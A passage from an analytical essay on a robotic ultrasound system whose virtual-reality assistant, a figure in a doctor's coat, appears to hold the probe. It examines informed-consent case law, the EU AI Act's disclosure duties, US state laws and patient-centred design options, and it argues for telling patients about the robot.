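Perna, however, had chosen a particular doctor, who was named on the form. A patient referred for an ultrasound usually has not chosen who will perform it, and the virtual woman is not a real practitioner whose services the clinic promised and then withheld. The court also strongly emphasized how private a decision it is who may cut open one's body. A scan only touches the skin, although the court said that any touching without consent is a battery.

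The clinic's best argument is that the robot is an instrument, not a substitute for anyone, and that the operator who sets its path and can stop it is the person performing the scan. This is persuasive for a remote-controlled robot, where a sonographer's hand directs every tilt of the probe. It is less persuasive in Munich, where the operator sets two end points and then watches, and weaker still when software chooses the target and judges the images.

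*Walter Starozytnyk et al. v. Dr. Steven M. Reich*, a later New Jersey appeal, gives the clinic some support. The patient got the spinal surgeon he had agreed to but was mistaken about which vascular surgeon was assisting. He could show no injury from the switch, and the court rejected his claims for battery, breach of contract and breach of the surgeon's duty of loyalty. The clinic could argue that its operator is like the surgeon and the robot like the assistant. Clare could answer that the robot did the whole scan, so she was mistaken about the main performer rather than an assistant.

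The doctor's coat raises a different legal problem, because it suggests training that the assistant lacks. *Surgery by an Unauthorized Surgeon as a Battery* (Lundmark, 1996) defined ghost surgery as surgery by someone to whom the patient has not consented. New Jersey's highest court quoted this definition in *Howard v. University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey* (2002). In that case, a patient said that his surgeon had misrepresented his experience and credentials. The surgeon had operated himself, so *Perna* did not help the patient. The court did not let him sue for deceit, but it let him claim that he had not given informed consent. The coat is closer to *Howard* than to *Perna*, which better fits the hand, because the hand suggests that someone else is doing the work.

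*Perna* also shows how a clinic can avoid the problem. The court said that doctors in a group practice may tell a patient that any of them might operate, and the patient may accept any or all of them. A clinic could likewise state in its appointment letter that a robot will move the probe while a sonographer supervises.

The timing of the explanation also matters. Wheeler (2016), in *Patients choosing doctors*, discusses an English case in which Mrs Jones expected a well-regarded surgeon to operate on her spine. She learned only as she was about to go into the operating theatre that someone else would do it, and she came out of surgery with serious nerve damage. Expert surgeons for both sides agreed that by then she was unlikely to have decided freely, and the court found the hospital in breach of its duty. Wheeler stresses that the case is about timing and does not give patients a right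 to a particular surgeon.

An ultrasound patient is dressed and sitting in a chair, so she can leave more easily than Mrs Jones could, and an explanation on the day may be early enough. An explanation is probably too late once she is wearing the headset and has gel on her arm. A patient who has taken a day off work and travelled for three hours is also under some pressure to go ahead, which is a good reason to mention the robot in the letter.

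### A worked example with 1,000 patients

Hospitals can be misled if they judge the virtual assistant by how many patients agree to be scanned. The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows why.

| What the clinic offers | Patients who accept, out of 1,000 (invented) |
|---|---|
| An accurate display that shows the robot moving the probe | 700 |
| The illusion, without an explanation | 850 |
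| The illusion, after an explanation | 760 |

If the 700 patients who accept the accurate display would also accept the illusion, the unexplained illusion gains 150 more. Of these, 60 are calmed by the woman's voice and the sight of her hand, and would stay if they knew that she was a program and that a motor was moving the probe. The other 90 agree only because they think a person is holding it, and would leave if they were told the truth. Until then, the two groups look the same, because all 150 patients sit still, finish the scan and perhaps give it the same trust score.

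Clare is one of the 90. Ruth might belong to either group, and she may not know which until she hears the explanation.

A clinic that reported a rise from 700 to 850 would be counting 90 people who had not agreed to a robotic scan in any useful sense. Without them, the rise is 60, which is still worthwhile and which the clinic can achieve without hiding anything.

Changing the split between calmed and misled patients does not make concealment look better, because the clinic gains exactly as many patients from it as would refuse if they knew. If 140 of the extra patients are calmed and ten are misled, the clinic loses only ten scans by explaining the display, so it has little reason not to. If ten are calmed and 140 are misled, it loses 140 scans, but only because nearly all the extra patients would have refused had they known.

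Some of those who leave may be harmed. Suppose 70 of the 90 wait for a human sonographer, 20 have no scan, and one of those 20 has a dangerous blood clot. This is a serious drawback of honesty and the best argument for hiding the robot. The UK Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem by saying that a doctor who thinks one option is better should explain why to the patient. A nurse could talk with each of the 20 for ten minutes and might persuade some of them. If any still refuse, the law generally lets competent adults make that choice, even if it is a bad one.

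Many of the 700 would also falsely believe that the woman was holding the probe if nobody explained the display. They would have agreed without the illusion, but some might still have wanted to know about it, and under *Perna* a patient doesn't have to show that she would have refused.

Real figures would be harder to interpret. Some people, including several Munich volunteers, dislike being unable to see the robot. If 20 of the 700 refused the headset for this reason, the illusion would have to attract 170 new patients to reach 850. A clumsy explanation could also frighten people off, so the gap between 850 and 760 might overstate how many had relied on the false belief. Researchers could ask the patients who left why they did. The Munich trial cannot provide these numbers, because everyone in it had already agreed to be scanned by a robot.

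### Agreeing in advance to an illusion

Ruth might say, "Don't tell me how it works, just get it over with." The UK Supreme Court accepted that a person can decide not to hear about the risks of a treatment, and that a doctor need not discuss them with someone who makes this clear. A clinic could therefore leave out the details of the motors if Ruth asked it to. But her request would not mean she had agreed to be shown something false, and it would not entitle anyone to say yes if she later asked whether a real person was holding the probe.

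Blinded drug trials are a better model. Participants know that they may get either the drug or a placebo, and they agree not to be told which. A clinic with both robots and remote sonographers could tell patients, "A person or a machine will be guiding the probe, and the picture will look the same either way. You can ask at any time, and we'll tell you which it is." Ruth would then be uncertain but not mistaken. The uncertainty might not calm her, and it might even make her more anxious. Saying this would also be dishonest at a clinic where a machine always guides the probe.

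Even under an agreement like this, a patient needs to learn some things before the scan, such as how to stop the robot, because she may need to do so within seconds. The clinic should also offer the scan without the virtual woman. *Knowledge Isn't Power*, a 2025 paper on social robots and informed consent by computer scientists and legal scholars at the University of Manitoba, discusses take-it-or-leave-it contracts. Its example is a parent who has to accept a company's terms to get a robot that helps a child with autism. If Ruth can have a scan only by accepting the illusion, her signature doesn't show that she wants the illusion, because she may have signed only because she needs the scan.

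### Changing one's mind during the scan

British government guidance describes consent as "usually a process, rather than a one-off event" (quoted from the judgment in Mrs Jones's case in Hodge Jones & Allen's *Patient's Rights Revisited*, 2015). A patient can withdraw consent at any moment during a scan, but only if she knows how and feels able to.

*Knowledge Isn't Power* describes an experiment that should worry designers. Participants did dull tasks and knew they could quit whenever they liked. When they tried to, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed, some after protesting repeatedly. Many thought the robot was broken or mistaken. Those who obeyed gave in to it as if it were a person, but some said they did so because they believed it couldn't respond to anything unexpected, which made arguing seem pointless.

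The Munich assistant isn't designed to press anyone to continue, and a patient in pain has a stronger reason to stop than someone bored by a task. Even so, a patient might stay silent because she doesn't want to be rude to the woman or thinks a program won't understand.

The paper concludes more broadly that giving people information may not be enough for informed consent, because they may react socially to lifelike machines even when they know the machines are not people. Taken to its limit, this argument would also rule out informed consent whenever a charming nurse is present. The paper replies that a nurse can be influenced in return, while a robot can influence people's feelings without having any of its own. It also cites research in which people reacted more strongly to physical robots than to figures on a screen. The Munich assistant is a picture, but a real robotic arm presses on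 the patient's skin in time with her movements, so it is unclear whether the findings on physical robots or those on screen figures apply to her.

This argument supports adding other protections to an explanation, not omitting it. According to the paper, contract law also presumes that people who deal face to face can judge for themselves who the other party is. A clinic should not rely on that presumption when a patient is wearing a headset.

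The July 2025 system creates a more serious legal problem because it did not always act on patients' requests. If a patient tells the assistant to stop and the arm continues, the robot is touching someone who has withdrawn her consent. A court might treat this as negligence rather than battery, because nobody meant to ignore her. In either case, the clinic would have to explain why a patient's right to stop the robot depended on software known to make speech-recognition errors.

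### Patients who cannot decide for themselves

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires staff to assume that adults can make their own decisions unless there is evidence that they can't. Capacity depends on the decision and when they have to make it. They must be able to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate their choice. A woman with early dementia might therefore validly agree to a robotic scan even if she has forgotten the conversation by the evening.

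Her consent was valid when she gave it, but if she forgets while the probe is still moving, she may no longer know that she can withdraw it.

If she cannot make the decision even with help, staff must act in her best interests, take account of her wishes and feelings, consult the people close to her where practicable, and consider whether a less restrictive option would do. These duties do not rule out a comforting illusion, but the clinic's convenience is not one of her interests. The AMA's rule provides a useful safeguard by requiring the surgeon to notify whoever decides on the patient's behalf, so that at least one person on her side knows what is moving the probe.

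The UK Supreme Court also excused doctors from consulting a patient who needs urgent treatment and is unconscious. This exception hardly matters here, because an unconscious patient doesn't see the display.

A parent usually decides for a young child, but the child still needs an explanation she can follow. *Knowledge Isn't Power* reports that children treat robots as friends and tell them secrets they would not tell an adult. The July assistant passes on what patients tell it, so a child should know that the woman will tell the doctor.

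The paper also cites DiPaola and Calo's argument that a design can create vulnerability, which is not a fixed trait of certain people. A healthy adult who can't see the room and has a machine pressing on her arm is more vulnerable than she was in the waiting room, so it is better to ask for her consent there.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices outright, including the use of purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

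Clare's case fits much of this description. The display impaired her ability to decide, and she accepted a scan she would otherwise have refused. But a painless scan with good pictures is not significant harm, so the ban would probably not apply. It might apply if the illusion led patients to endure an injury because they were waiting for the woman to ease off.

A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, says that the ban should not affect practices in medical treatment that follow the applicable law and medical standards, such as obtaining the explicit consent of the patient or her legal representative. This protects a clinic that has explained the display, but offers much less protection to one that has not, because the exemption depends on following the consent rules that such a clinic may have broken.

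The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, postponing many duties for high-risk AI. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*, the duties for AI inside regulated products such as robot-assisted surgical devices will now start in August 2028.

The most important duty for the virtual woman comes from Article 50, which requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary of the changes by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the postponement does not cover it.

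Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) explain how to comply. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, saying they would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). By 5 November, it described them as adopted and offered the translations (*Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, 2026).

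Under these guidelines, a system that presents a figure in a doctor's coat must tell patients explicitly that she is artificial, at the latest when they first interact with her. It is not enough that she never says she is human. The guidelines list avatars in virtual reality and voice assistants in health care among the systems covered. Measures that do not meet the guidelines include a notice buried in terms and conditions, a vague word such as "assistant", and humanlike images that may mislead.

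The clinic could not easily argue that the assistant is obviously artificial. Visible mechanical parts make this more obvious, which might help in augmented reality, but they show only that the arm is a machine, not that the voice is. The European Commission gives realistic avatars in virtual or augmented reality as an example where the exception for obvious cases does not apply. One clear notice is usually enough, though reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as health advice or conversations with older people. The system must also tell the truth if a patient asks what it is.

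The duty falls on the provider, which is usually the company that sells the system but can also be a hospital that builds its own assistant. It still applies when a physician is in the background. In the July 2025 system, a language model composes what the patient hears, and a notice is unnecessary only if a human has properly reviewed and sent each answer. Systems that researchers build and use solely for scientific research are exempt, which would cover a trial like the one in Munich but not routine scans at a clinic.

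These notices, like the reminders that Babel and colleagues propose, cover what the woman is but not what moves the probe. The guidelines' statement that notices should avoid "any risks of deception or manipulation" is about making clear that the interaction is artificial, although a regulator might read it more broadly. Another part of Article 50 requires AI-generated pictures and sound to carry marks that software can detect. The guidelines exclude images produced by simple data processing, such as a rendered frame, so the hand probably needs no mark, and a patient could not see one anyway.

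Other EU laws are more relevant to the assistant's apparent control of the probe. The European Commission points out that consumer law already forbids misleading people about the main characteristics of a service, even where the use of AI is obvious. A private clinic that sold Clare a scan might have broken this rule if who or what performs the scan is a main characteristic. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also prohibits pictures and other signs that may mislead a patient about a device's purpose, safety or performance by suggesting it has functions it does not have. A picture of a woman steering a probe she can't control seems to fit this wording quite well, although the lawmakers were probably thinking of labels and advertisements.

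### American state laws and voluntary standards

California and Texas have rules on AI in health care, and standards bodies in Britain and the United States have published guidance for robot designers. The table shows how each applies to a virtual woman in a doctor's coat who never says she is human.

| Rule | What it requires | The coat and the silence | The hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 489 | No terms, letters or phrases implying that a licensed person is providing the AI's care or advice | A plain coat contains no words, so the ban may not reach it; a badge saying "Dr" would be much riskier | Not mentioned |
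| California's AB 3030 | A notice on AI-generated messages about a patient's health, with instructions for reaching a human | Her answers about the patient's health need the notice, whatever she wears | Not mentioned |
| Texas's HB 149 | Health-care providers must tell patients about the AI no later than the day of treatment, except in an emergency | The provider must tell them even if it seems obvious | Not mentioned |
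| BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots | Designers should identify ethical hazards, such as deception, and reduce them | A hazard to justify or remove | A hazard to justify or remove |
| IEEE 7001, an international standard on transparency | A scale for how well an autonomous system can explain itself to different groups of people | The scale rates explanations, not clothes | A good rating would require an understandable account of what the robot did and why |

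AB 3030 took effect at the start of 2025, and AB 489 and the Texas law at the start of 2026. States revise their AI laws often, so a clinic would need to check for later amendments.

AB 489 is meant to stop AI from passing as a licensed clinician. A doctor's coat on a virtual assistant can give that impression at least as well as a title, but the law bans terms, letters and phrases, and a court might be reluctant to extend that list to clothing. It is also uncertain whether the law covers the name "virtual sonographer", from the July 2025 system, because "virtual" suggests a program and many states do not license sonographers.

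AB 3030 exempts messages that a licensed human has read and reviewed. The exemption would not apply if a physician supervised the scan but didn't check each answer before the assistant spoke. The law covers messages about the patient's health, so an answer about an inflamed joint needs a notice, but a request to sit still probably does not.

The two standards are the only rules in the table that deal with the hand, and both are voluntary unless a regulator, a contract or a hospital's purchasing policy makes them binding. BS 8611 would at least require the designers to write down why the hand is worth the risk of deceiving someone. IEEE 7001 sets separate levels of transparency for different groups, including ordinary users and accident investigators, so a robot with detailed records could rate highly for investigators even if the patient did not know what was touching her.

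A Texas clinic could probably comply with the state's law by adding one sentence about AI to the forms patients sign on arrival, without mentioning the motor.

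## Ways to design the assistant

Ruth, who is frightened of machines, has come for a scan of her forearm. A clinic could present the same robot to her in at least seven ways. The table assumes that Maria, the operator, stays in the room and that Ruth holds a button that stops the robot's arm without relying on software to understand her. The last column describes a case in which the probe has started to hurt and Ruth says "stop", but the robot carries on.

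| Design | False beliefs that may remain | Evidence that it comforts people | If the robot ignores "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A talking robot with no human figure | That the robot understands everything she says or notices pain | People trusted a talking robot more than a silent one | She can see the arm still moving and has no figure to plead with |
| A figure beside the visible robot, who says she is a program and only explains | That the program steers the robot, unless she also denies this | No direct test, though conversation seems to explain much of the Munich result | She may repeat herself to the figure, but can see the arm |
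| A figure whose hand rests on the probe, with disclosure | Few at first, though pain may make her act as if the hand were in control | Munich volunteers, who probably knew the truth, liked this display best | She may lose seconds asking the woman to ease off |
| The same hand without disclosure | Any of the five beliefs, though the metal arm is a clue | None from people who really believed in the hand | She is likely to plead with the woman, and may later blame the wrong person |
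| A robot hidden in virtual reality, by prior agreement | Few at first, but nothing she sees reminds her of the truth | Mixed in Munich; better for children having injections | She cannot see the fault or the button, and depends on touch and on Maria |
| Virtual reality with an abstract sign of the robot's movement | Fewer, if she reads the sign correctly | None yet | She can tell that the arm is still moving, if the sign shows its real motion |
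| A clinician who steers the robot remotely | That the clinician can feel how hard the probe presses | High ratings from patients, usually with staff beside them | The clinician can lift the probe; if the connection fails, staff can stop the arm |

Nothing in the evidence favours hiding the truth about the hand over explaining it, and the design that leaves the hand unexplained is also the most likely to delay Ruth in reaching for the button. Choosing among the other six designs is harder.

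### Machines without a helping hand

Ruth has little to misunderstand if the robot itself talks. The Munich group's neck-scanning robot earned high trust scores this way, and most of ARTHUR's patients in Düsseldorf were very satisfied. Automated breast ultrasound, in which a machine sweeps the probe across the breast, has no human figure either. *Patient acceptance and implementation of automated breast ultrasound* reports a median pain score of 0, and every participant said she would have the scan again. Of the 57 women who compared it with mammography, 56 found it more comfortable, though mammography squeezes the breast, so it is easy to improve on its comfort. These women were already in an intensive screening programme, so probably few were as frightened of medical machines as Ruth.

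The clinic could add a figure who sits beside the robot with her hands in her lap. She could say, "I'm a computer program. The robot follows a line that Maria set, and I can't change it," so that Ruth wouldn't mistake her for a person or think the program was steering the robot. Nobody has tested such a figure during a scan.

### How patients rate remotely steered scans

With a remote clinician, Ruth would have a trained person who decides where the probe goes and can hear her. The virtual hand only suggests such a person. In Barcelona, a radiologist steered the arm from another room of the hospital while an assistant with an emergency button stayed beside the patient. According to *Validation of a tele-robotic ultrasound system for abdomen and thyroid gland explorations*, 48 of the 51 people who had an abdominal scan agreed that they felt comfortable, as did 31 of the 37 who had a neck scan.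 The researchers had explained the method to everyone, and all the participants agreed that staff had answered their questions beforehand. This is some evidence that people can know how a robotic scan works and still feel at ease, although these people had volunteered for one.

Only eight of the 51 rated the pressure on the abdomen as higher than in an ordinary scan, but 20 of the 37 rated it higher on the neck. The Barcelona paper mentions an earlier suggestion that the neck has too little fat to cushion the probe and is too round for it to fit well. A forearm is also thin and round, so Ruth may need a gentler setting than an abdominal patient.

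Other studies report similar approval. In *5G-Based Telerobotic Ultrasound System Improves Access to Breast Examination*, 94% of patients were not afraid of the robot's arm and 90.4% were willing to have a remote scan. Ruth presumably belongs with the other 6%, and we can't learn anything about them from these percentages. *Telemedicine and 5G Technologies*, a 2026 review, cites a survey of 201 people in which 84% were satisfied, but notes that researchers have no standard way to measure satisfaction and often judge it by transmission delays or picture quality.

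*Human-like tele-health robotics for older adults* is more useful to a designer, because the researchers asked what had made people comfortable. A remote pilot examined the participants through a robot, and they mentioned being familiar with the pilot, talking with the pilot directly and having a clinician and researchers in the room. They also liked the robot's arm to lock in position once it had picked up a steady heart signal. Jerky or unexpected movements and uncertainty about how hard the robot would press made them less comfortable. A clinic can act on all of these findings without displaying a virtual hand.

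High ratings are poor evidence of a good scan, however. Luengo Gómez, Salmerón Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Telerobotic Versus Standard Ultrasound in the Assessment of the Abdomen and Pelvis*, examined 40 patients at a local hospital in southern Spain. A radiologist about 59 kilometres away scanned each patient through a robot, and a second radiologist, who did not know the results, then repeated the scan by hand. Patients gave the robotic scan an average of 8.43 out of 10, but it missed potentially relevant findings in 16 of them, which they had no way of noticing. The ordinary scan missed one in a single patient. Comfort scores are therefore a poor guide to the quality of a scan even when a radiologist steers the robot, and they are no better with a virtual woman.

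The remote scans also took 27 minutes on average, compared with 13 by hand. Remote control saves patients a journey but does not save clinicians time, so it does little for a clinic that is short of sonographers.

A clinic with a remote clinician could keep the virtual hand and make it nearly accurate. The clinician already moves a mock probe, and the figure's hand could copy that movement. Ruth would see roughly what was happening, and the nurse could honestly tell her that a person was guiding the probe.

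In Black and Salcudean's system, a novice scans the patient by hand, following a distant expert's instructions through a headset. In tests on a training block, the novices squeezed the thinner of two imitation blood vessels much less than the remote-controlled robot did. The vessel's flattening (0 means perfectly round) averaged 0.28 under the novices' hands, close to the 0.26 of an ordinary scan, and 0.47 under the robot. With this design too, the nurse would have to explain who was choosing the path.

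### Displays of where the robot will go next

Unexpected movement was one thing that made the older adults uncomfortable, and a display can make a robot's movements less unexpected without any human figure. In *Exploring Augmented Reality Visualizations for Communicating Robot Intent in Robotic Ultrasound*, Schreiter, Tan and colleagues compared several ways of showing a robot's upcoming movements in a headset. Six volunteers watched an arm lower a mock ultrasound probe towards an empty table. They preferred arrows, which showed the direction of travel as well as the next position. Spheres scored higher than arrows for ease of understanding (4.67 out of 5 compared with 4.33) but lower for how safe people felt (2.50 compared with 3.83). A full virtual copy of the probe blocked part of the view, and half the volunteers thought a progress display was unnecessary.

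Six people are too few to decide between arrows and spheres, and none of them had a robot approaching their own skin. But the result for the spheres suggests that a designer who checks only whether patients understand a display might choose one that makes them nervous.

Pictures may also work better than speech for this purpose. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), which did not involve a medical robot, participants said that visual feedback helped them understand the robot's plan more than sound did, and that they trusted the robot more when they had visual feedback. It might therefore help if Ruth's robot showed its path as well as describing it. The Munich group's July 2025 system already draws the planned path in a headset, but only for the physician.

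For virtual reality, Song and colleagues suggest combining a calm scene with abstract representations of the robot's state, so that patients remain aware of its movements. They do not specify what these would look like, but a ring around the virtual probe could, for example, change colour when the real probe touches the skin and turn grey when the arm has stopped.

The information the sign shows matters more than its shape. If it shows only the planned path, it will still look normal when the robot arm drifts off course or fails to stop when asked, even if Ruth's arm hurts. The sign should therefore show the robot arm's measured position and force, perhaps with the plan drawn faintly beside them to make any difference visible. *Dyadic Partnership(DP)* (2026) recommends that ultrasound robots show clinicians their planned paths and level of confidence, partly to prevent "silent errors". Patients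 have at least as much reason to want to know about these errors.

Errors in how a headset draws images can also worry people without cause. In the Munich trial, the headset showed the ultrasound image attached to the probe, but drew it in front of the patient's arm even where the arm should have hidden it. Participants misjudged where the probe was and began to doubt the system's accuracy.

### Stories timed to a child's injection

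Clinics already use virtual reality to disguise children's injections. *Immersive Virtual Reality in Alleviating Pain and Anxiety in Children During Immunization* (Chang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in Singapore of a two-minute story about a small yellow creature called Burp. In the story, Burp taps the child's left shoulder with a magic wand to release power for a crystal tower. The nurse follows the story on a tablet and gives the injection as the wand taps, so the child feels the needle while seeing the wand. The virtual probe in Munich works the same way.

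Thirty children aged 4 to 10 took part, and half were assigned to the headset. The children's fear fell more in the headset group (p = 0.04), and so did their parents' anxiety. Pain did not differ reliably between the groups when the researchers analysed the children as originally assigned (p = 0.13). One child refused to wear the headset.

A larger trial found an effect on pain too. De La Cruz Herrera, Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues (2025), in *Use of virtual reality in the reduction of pain*, studied 300 children in Catalonia, aged 3 or 6, who each needed two vaccines. Of the children shown a virtual reality story timed to the injections, 53.3% reported no pain from the first one, compared with 25.3% of those given ordinary comforts such as a parent's arms or stickers. Median heart rate fell from 113 to 105 beats a minute with the headset and rose from 112 to 118 without it. The Munich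 recordings showed no comparable physical benefit. But everyone in the Catalan trial knew which children had the headset, and the researchers' affiliations include the company that made the story.

Patients also need to keep still during ultrasound. *Virtual reality for paediatric needle procedural pain*, by Chan, Hovenden and colleagues, reports relevant results from two Australian trials. In an emergency department, 83% of children with a headset needed at most one person to hold them, compared with 51% of those without one. For outpatient blood tests, the figures were 81% and 33%. The headset's maker helped fund the research. A 2026 review, *Immersive Virtual Reality for Pediatric Procedural Pain and Anxiety*, more cautiously describes virtual reality as often better than routine care but sometimes no better than simpler distractions, and supports offering it rather than requiring it.

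These trials make it plausible that a disguise could help Ruth, but the children's situation was safer than hers. A parent had agreed to the headset, and a trained nurse held the needle and could see the child, whereas the machine behind Ruth's picture cannot detect a wince. An injection also takes only seconds, so the child has little to decide once it begins, while Ruth's scan lasts minutes and she might want to stop at any point.

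Burp is also clearly a character in a story. A child may believe that the wand caused the tap, but is unlikely to mistake Burp for a nurse checking on the injection. A realistic woman in a doctor's coat makes that mistake easy. An adult version could avoid it by showing, say, a cat walking along Ruth's arm in time with the probe. The touch would still have a pleasant apparent cause, and Ruth would be unlikely to expect the cat to adjust the pressure. Nobody seems to have tried this with robotic ultrasound, and some adults would find it silly.

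Some children also took their headsets off. In Catalonia, 30 of the 150 removed theirs before the story ended, though after the second injection. In the Australian trials, 14 of 64 children and 9 of 63 removed theirs for at least part of the procedure. Ruth fears machines, so it would be bad for her to learn about the robot by taking off her headset during a scan that nobody had explained and finding a metal arm pressing on her skin.

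### Choosing a design for Ruth

It is hard to predict whether Ruth would prefer to see the robot. She may find the arm the most frightening part, or she may worry more when it is hidden, as some of the Munich volunteers did. The clinic could let her watch the robot move at a distance, try the headset for a minute and then decide. Song and colleagues recommend adjusting immersion and transparency to each patient. That is reasonable for the scenery and technical detail, but every patient needs to know how to stop the robot.

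Whether to show the virtual hand on the probe is a harder decision, because it may add some comfort but also gives Ruth someone to plead with. Until researchers have tested its effect separately, a cautious clinic would show the virtual woman with her hands in her lap by default and offer the hand on the probe to patients who like the idea.

Letting the assistant pass on requests, as the July 2025 system does, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because that system failed to carry out about one patient request in seven. If the failures were independent, two attempts would both fail only once in 49 times, but software that fails on a voice or phrase once will probably fail on it again. Speed is another limit. Song and colleagues report average delays of 80 milliseconds to recognise speech and 860 to compose a reply. If commands take as long as replies, the robot would receive a spoken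 "stop" almost a second after Ruth finished saying it, whereas a button avoids both the delay and the failed requests.

Song and colleagues propose that the assistant nod or quickly say "uh-hum", because some volunteers in the first trial were unsure whether she had heard them. This suits ordinary conversation, but if Ruth says "that hurts" and the assistant nods, Ruth will think help is coming and may wait for it. The assistant should acknowledge a request to stop or press less hard only when the robot's sensors confirm the change. Otherwise, she should tell Ruth to press the button.

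A remote clinician would give Ruth someone to talk to and leave her with the fewest false beliefs, but most clinics could not provide one for every scan. Clinics that have a remote clinician for a few hours each week could reserve those hours for very frightened patients and for those who cannot use a button. Ruth would qualify, provided that a remote scan would be as useful as an ordinary one for answering her doctor's question.

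### A disclosure script and a check of understanding

Suppose Ruth is considering the figure with her hand on the probe. The nurse could tell her the following in about a minute, before anyone brings out the headset or the gel:

> "A robot is going to scan your arm. Maria will watch you the whole time and can stop it at once. You can stop it too, with this button. A motor moves the probe along a line that Maria has set. In the headset you'll see a woman whose hand seems to hold the probe. She's a computer program, not a nurse, and nobody is speaking through her. Her hand just follows the probe. She can't see your face or make the probe press less, so if it hurts, press the button and don't wait for her. Some people like having her there anyway, and some don't. Would you like her there, or would you rather do without? You can also wait for a scan by a person, which would take about three weeks."

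The script mentions Maria and the button before the motor, so Ruth learns who can help her before she hears the part that may frighten her. It also gives the woman's limits as instructions, because "don't wait for her" is easier to act on than a description of the software. For the July system, the nurse would instead say that the woman passes Ruth's answers on to the doctor and sometimes gets them wrong.

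Asking "Do you understand?" is a poor check, since an anxious person may say yes just to end the conversation. The nurse would learn more by asking Ruth to explain the plan in her own words and letting her practise.

| What the nurse says | What shows that Ruth has understood | If she has not |
|---|---|---|
| "What will be moving the probe?" | The robot, a motor or a machine | Explain again; if she still names the woman, leave the figure out |
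| "What will you do if it hurts?" | Press the button; "tell the lady" is not enough | Explain again and practise |
| "Who's keeping an eye on you?" | Maria | Introduce Maria and show Ruth where she will sit |
| "Put the headset on and try the button," while the arm moves well away from her | She finds the button by touch and the arm stops | Change the button or its position; if she still cannot use it, choose a scan by a person |

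Practising with the button matters most, because Ruth could answer every question correctly and still fumble for a button she can't see. Practice also lets her find out for herself that the robot responds to her, which may calm her more than being told. After the scan, the nurse could ask again what had been moving the probe. If many patients who had answered correctly beforehand now said it was the virtual woman, the clinic would know that the effect of its explanation doesn't last through the scan.

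Nobody has tested this wording. A clinic should try it first with people who know nothing about the system, including some who are old, hard of hearing or not fluent in the language.

### If the explanation brings back the fear

Someone who is afraid of machines may find "a motor moves the probe" the most frightening sentence in the script. If Ruth pictures the motor throughout the scan, the explanation could undo any comfort the woman provides. A nurse who has seen a patient panic might reasonably wonder whether mentioning the motor is kind.

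The virtual woman may still calm a patient who knows that the woman is an illusion, as the Munich volunteers' comments and trials of openly labelled placebos suggest. The children in Singapore offer a little more support, because staff had briefed them about the cartoon and they had come to the clinic for an injection, but the cartoon may simply have distracted them. Researchers have not yet tested a virtual hand on adults who fear the machine behind it and have been told that the hand is an illusion.

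Information can also reduce fear. *Effects of Virtual Reality Education on Procedural Pain and Anxiety During Venipuncture* cites research in which explaining a painful procedure to children and teaching them ways to cope eased their pain and anxiety. In the paper's own trial, children wear a headset in which a cartoon character explains the blood test they are about to have. The Munich woman could likewise show Ruth the robot, the path and the button, then leave before the scan began.

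A clinic could go further and treat the fear. *Automated virtual reality therapy to treat needle fears (trypanophobia) in adolescents* describes an Oxford programme that gradually exposes people to what they fear while a team member stays in the room. Ruth could likewise meet a virtual robot across the room, then beside her, then touching her arm. The programme takes two to three hours, which is too long for one routine scan but might be worthwhile for someone who needs a scan every few months.

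Mentioning the robot in the appointment letter gives Ruth time to choose, but she may spend the days before the scan dreading it and then not come. The letter would probably serve her better if it mentioned the robot in a short, plain sentence rather than a long description, and gave the name and telephone number of someone who will answer questions and can book a human sonographer instead.
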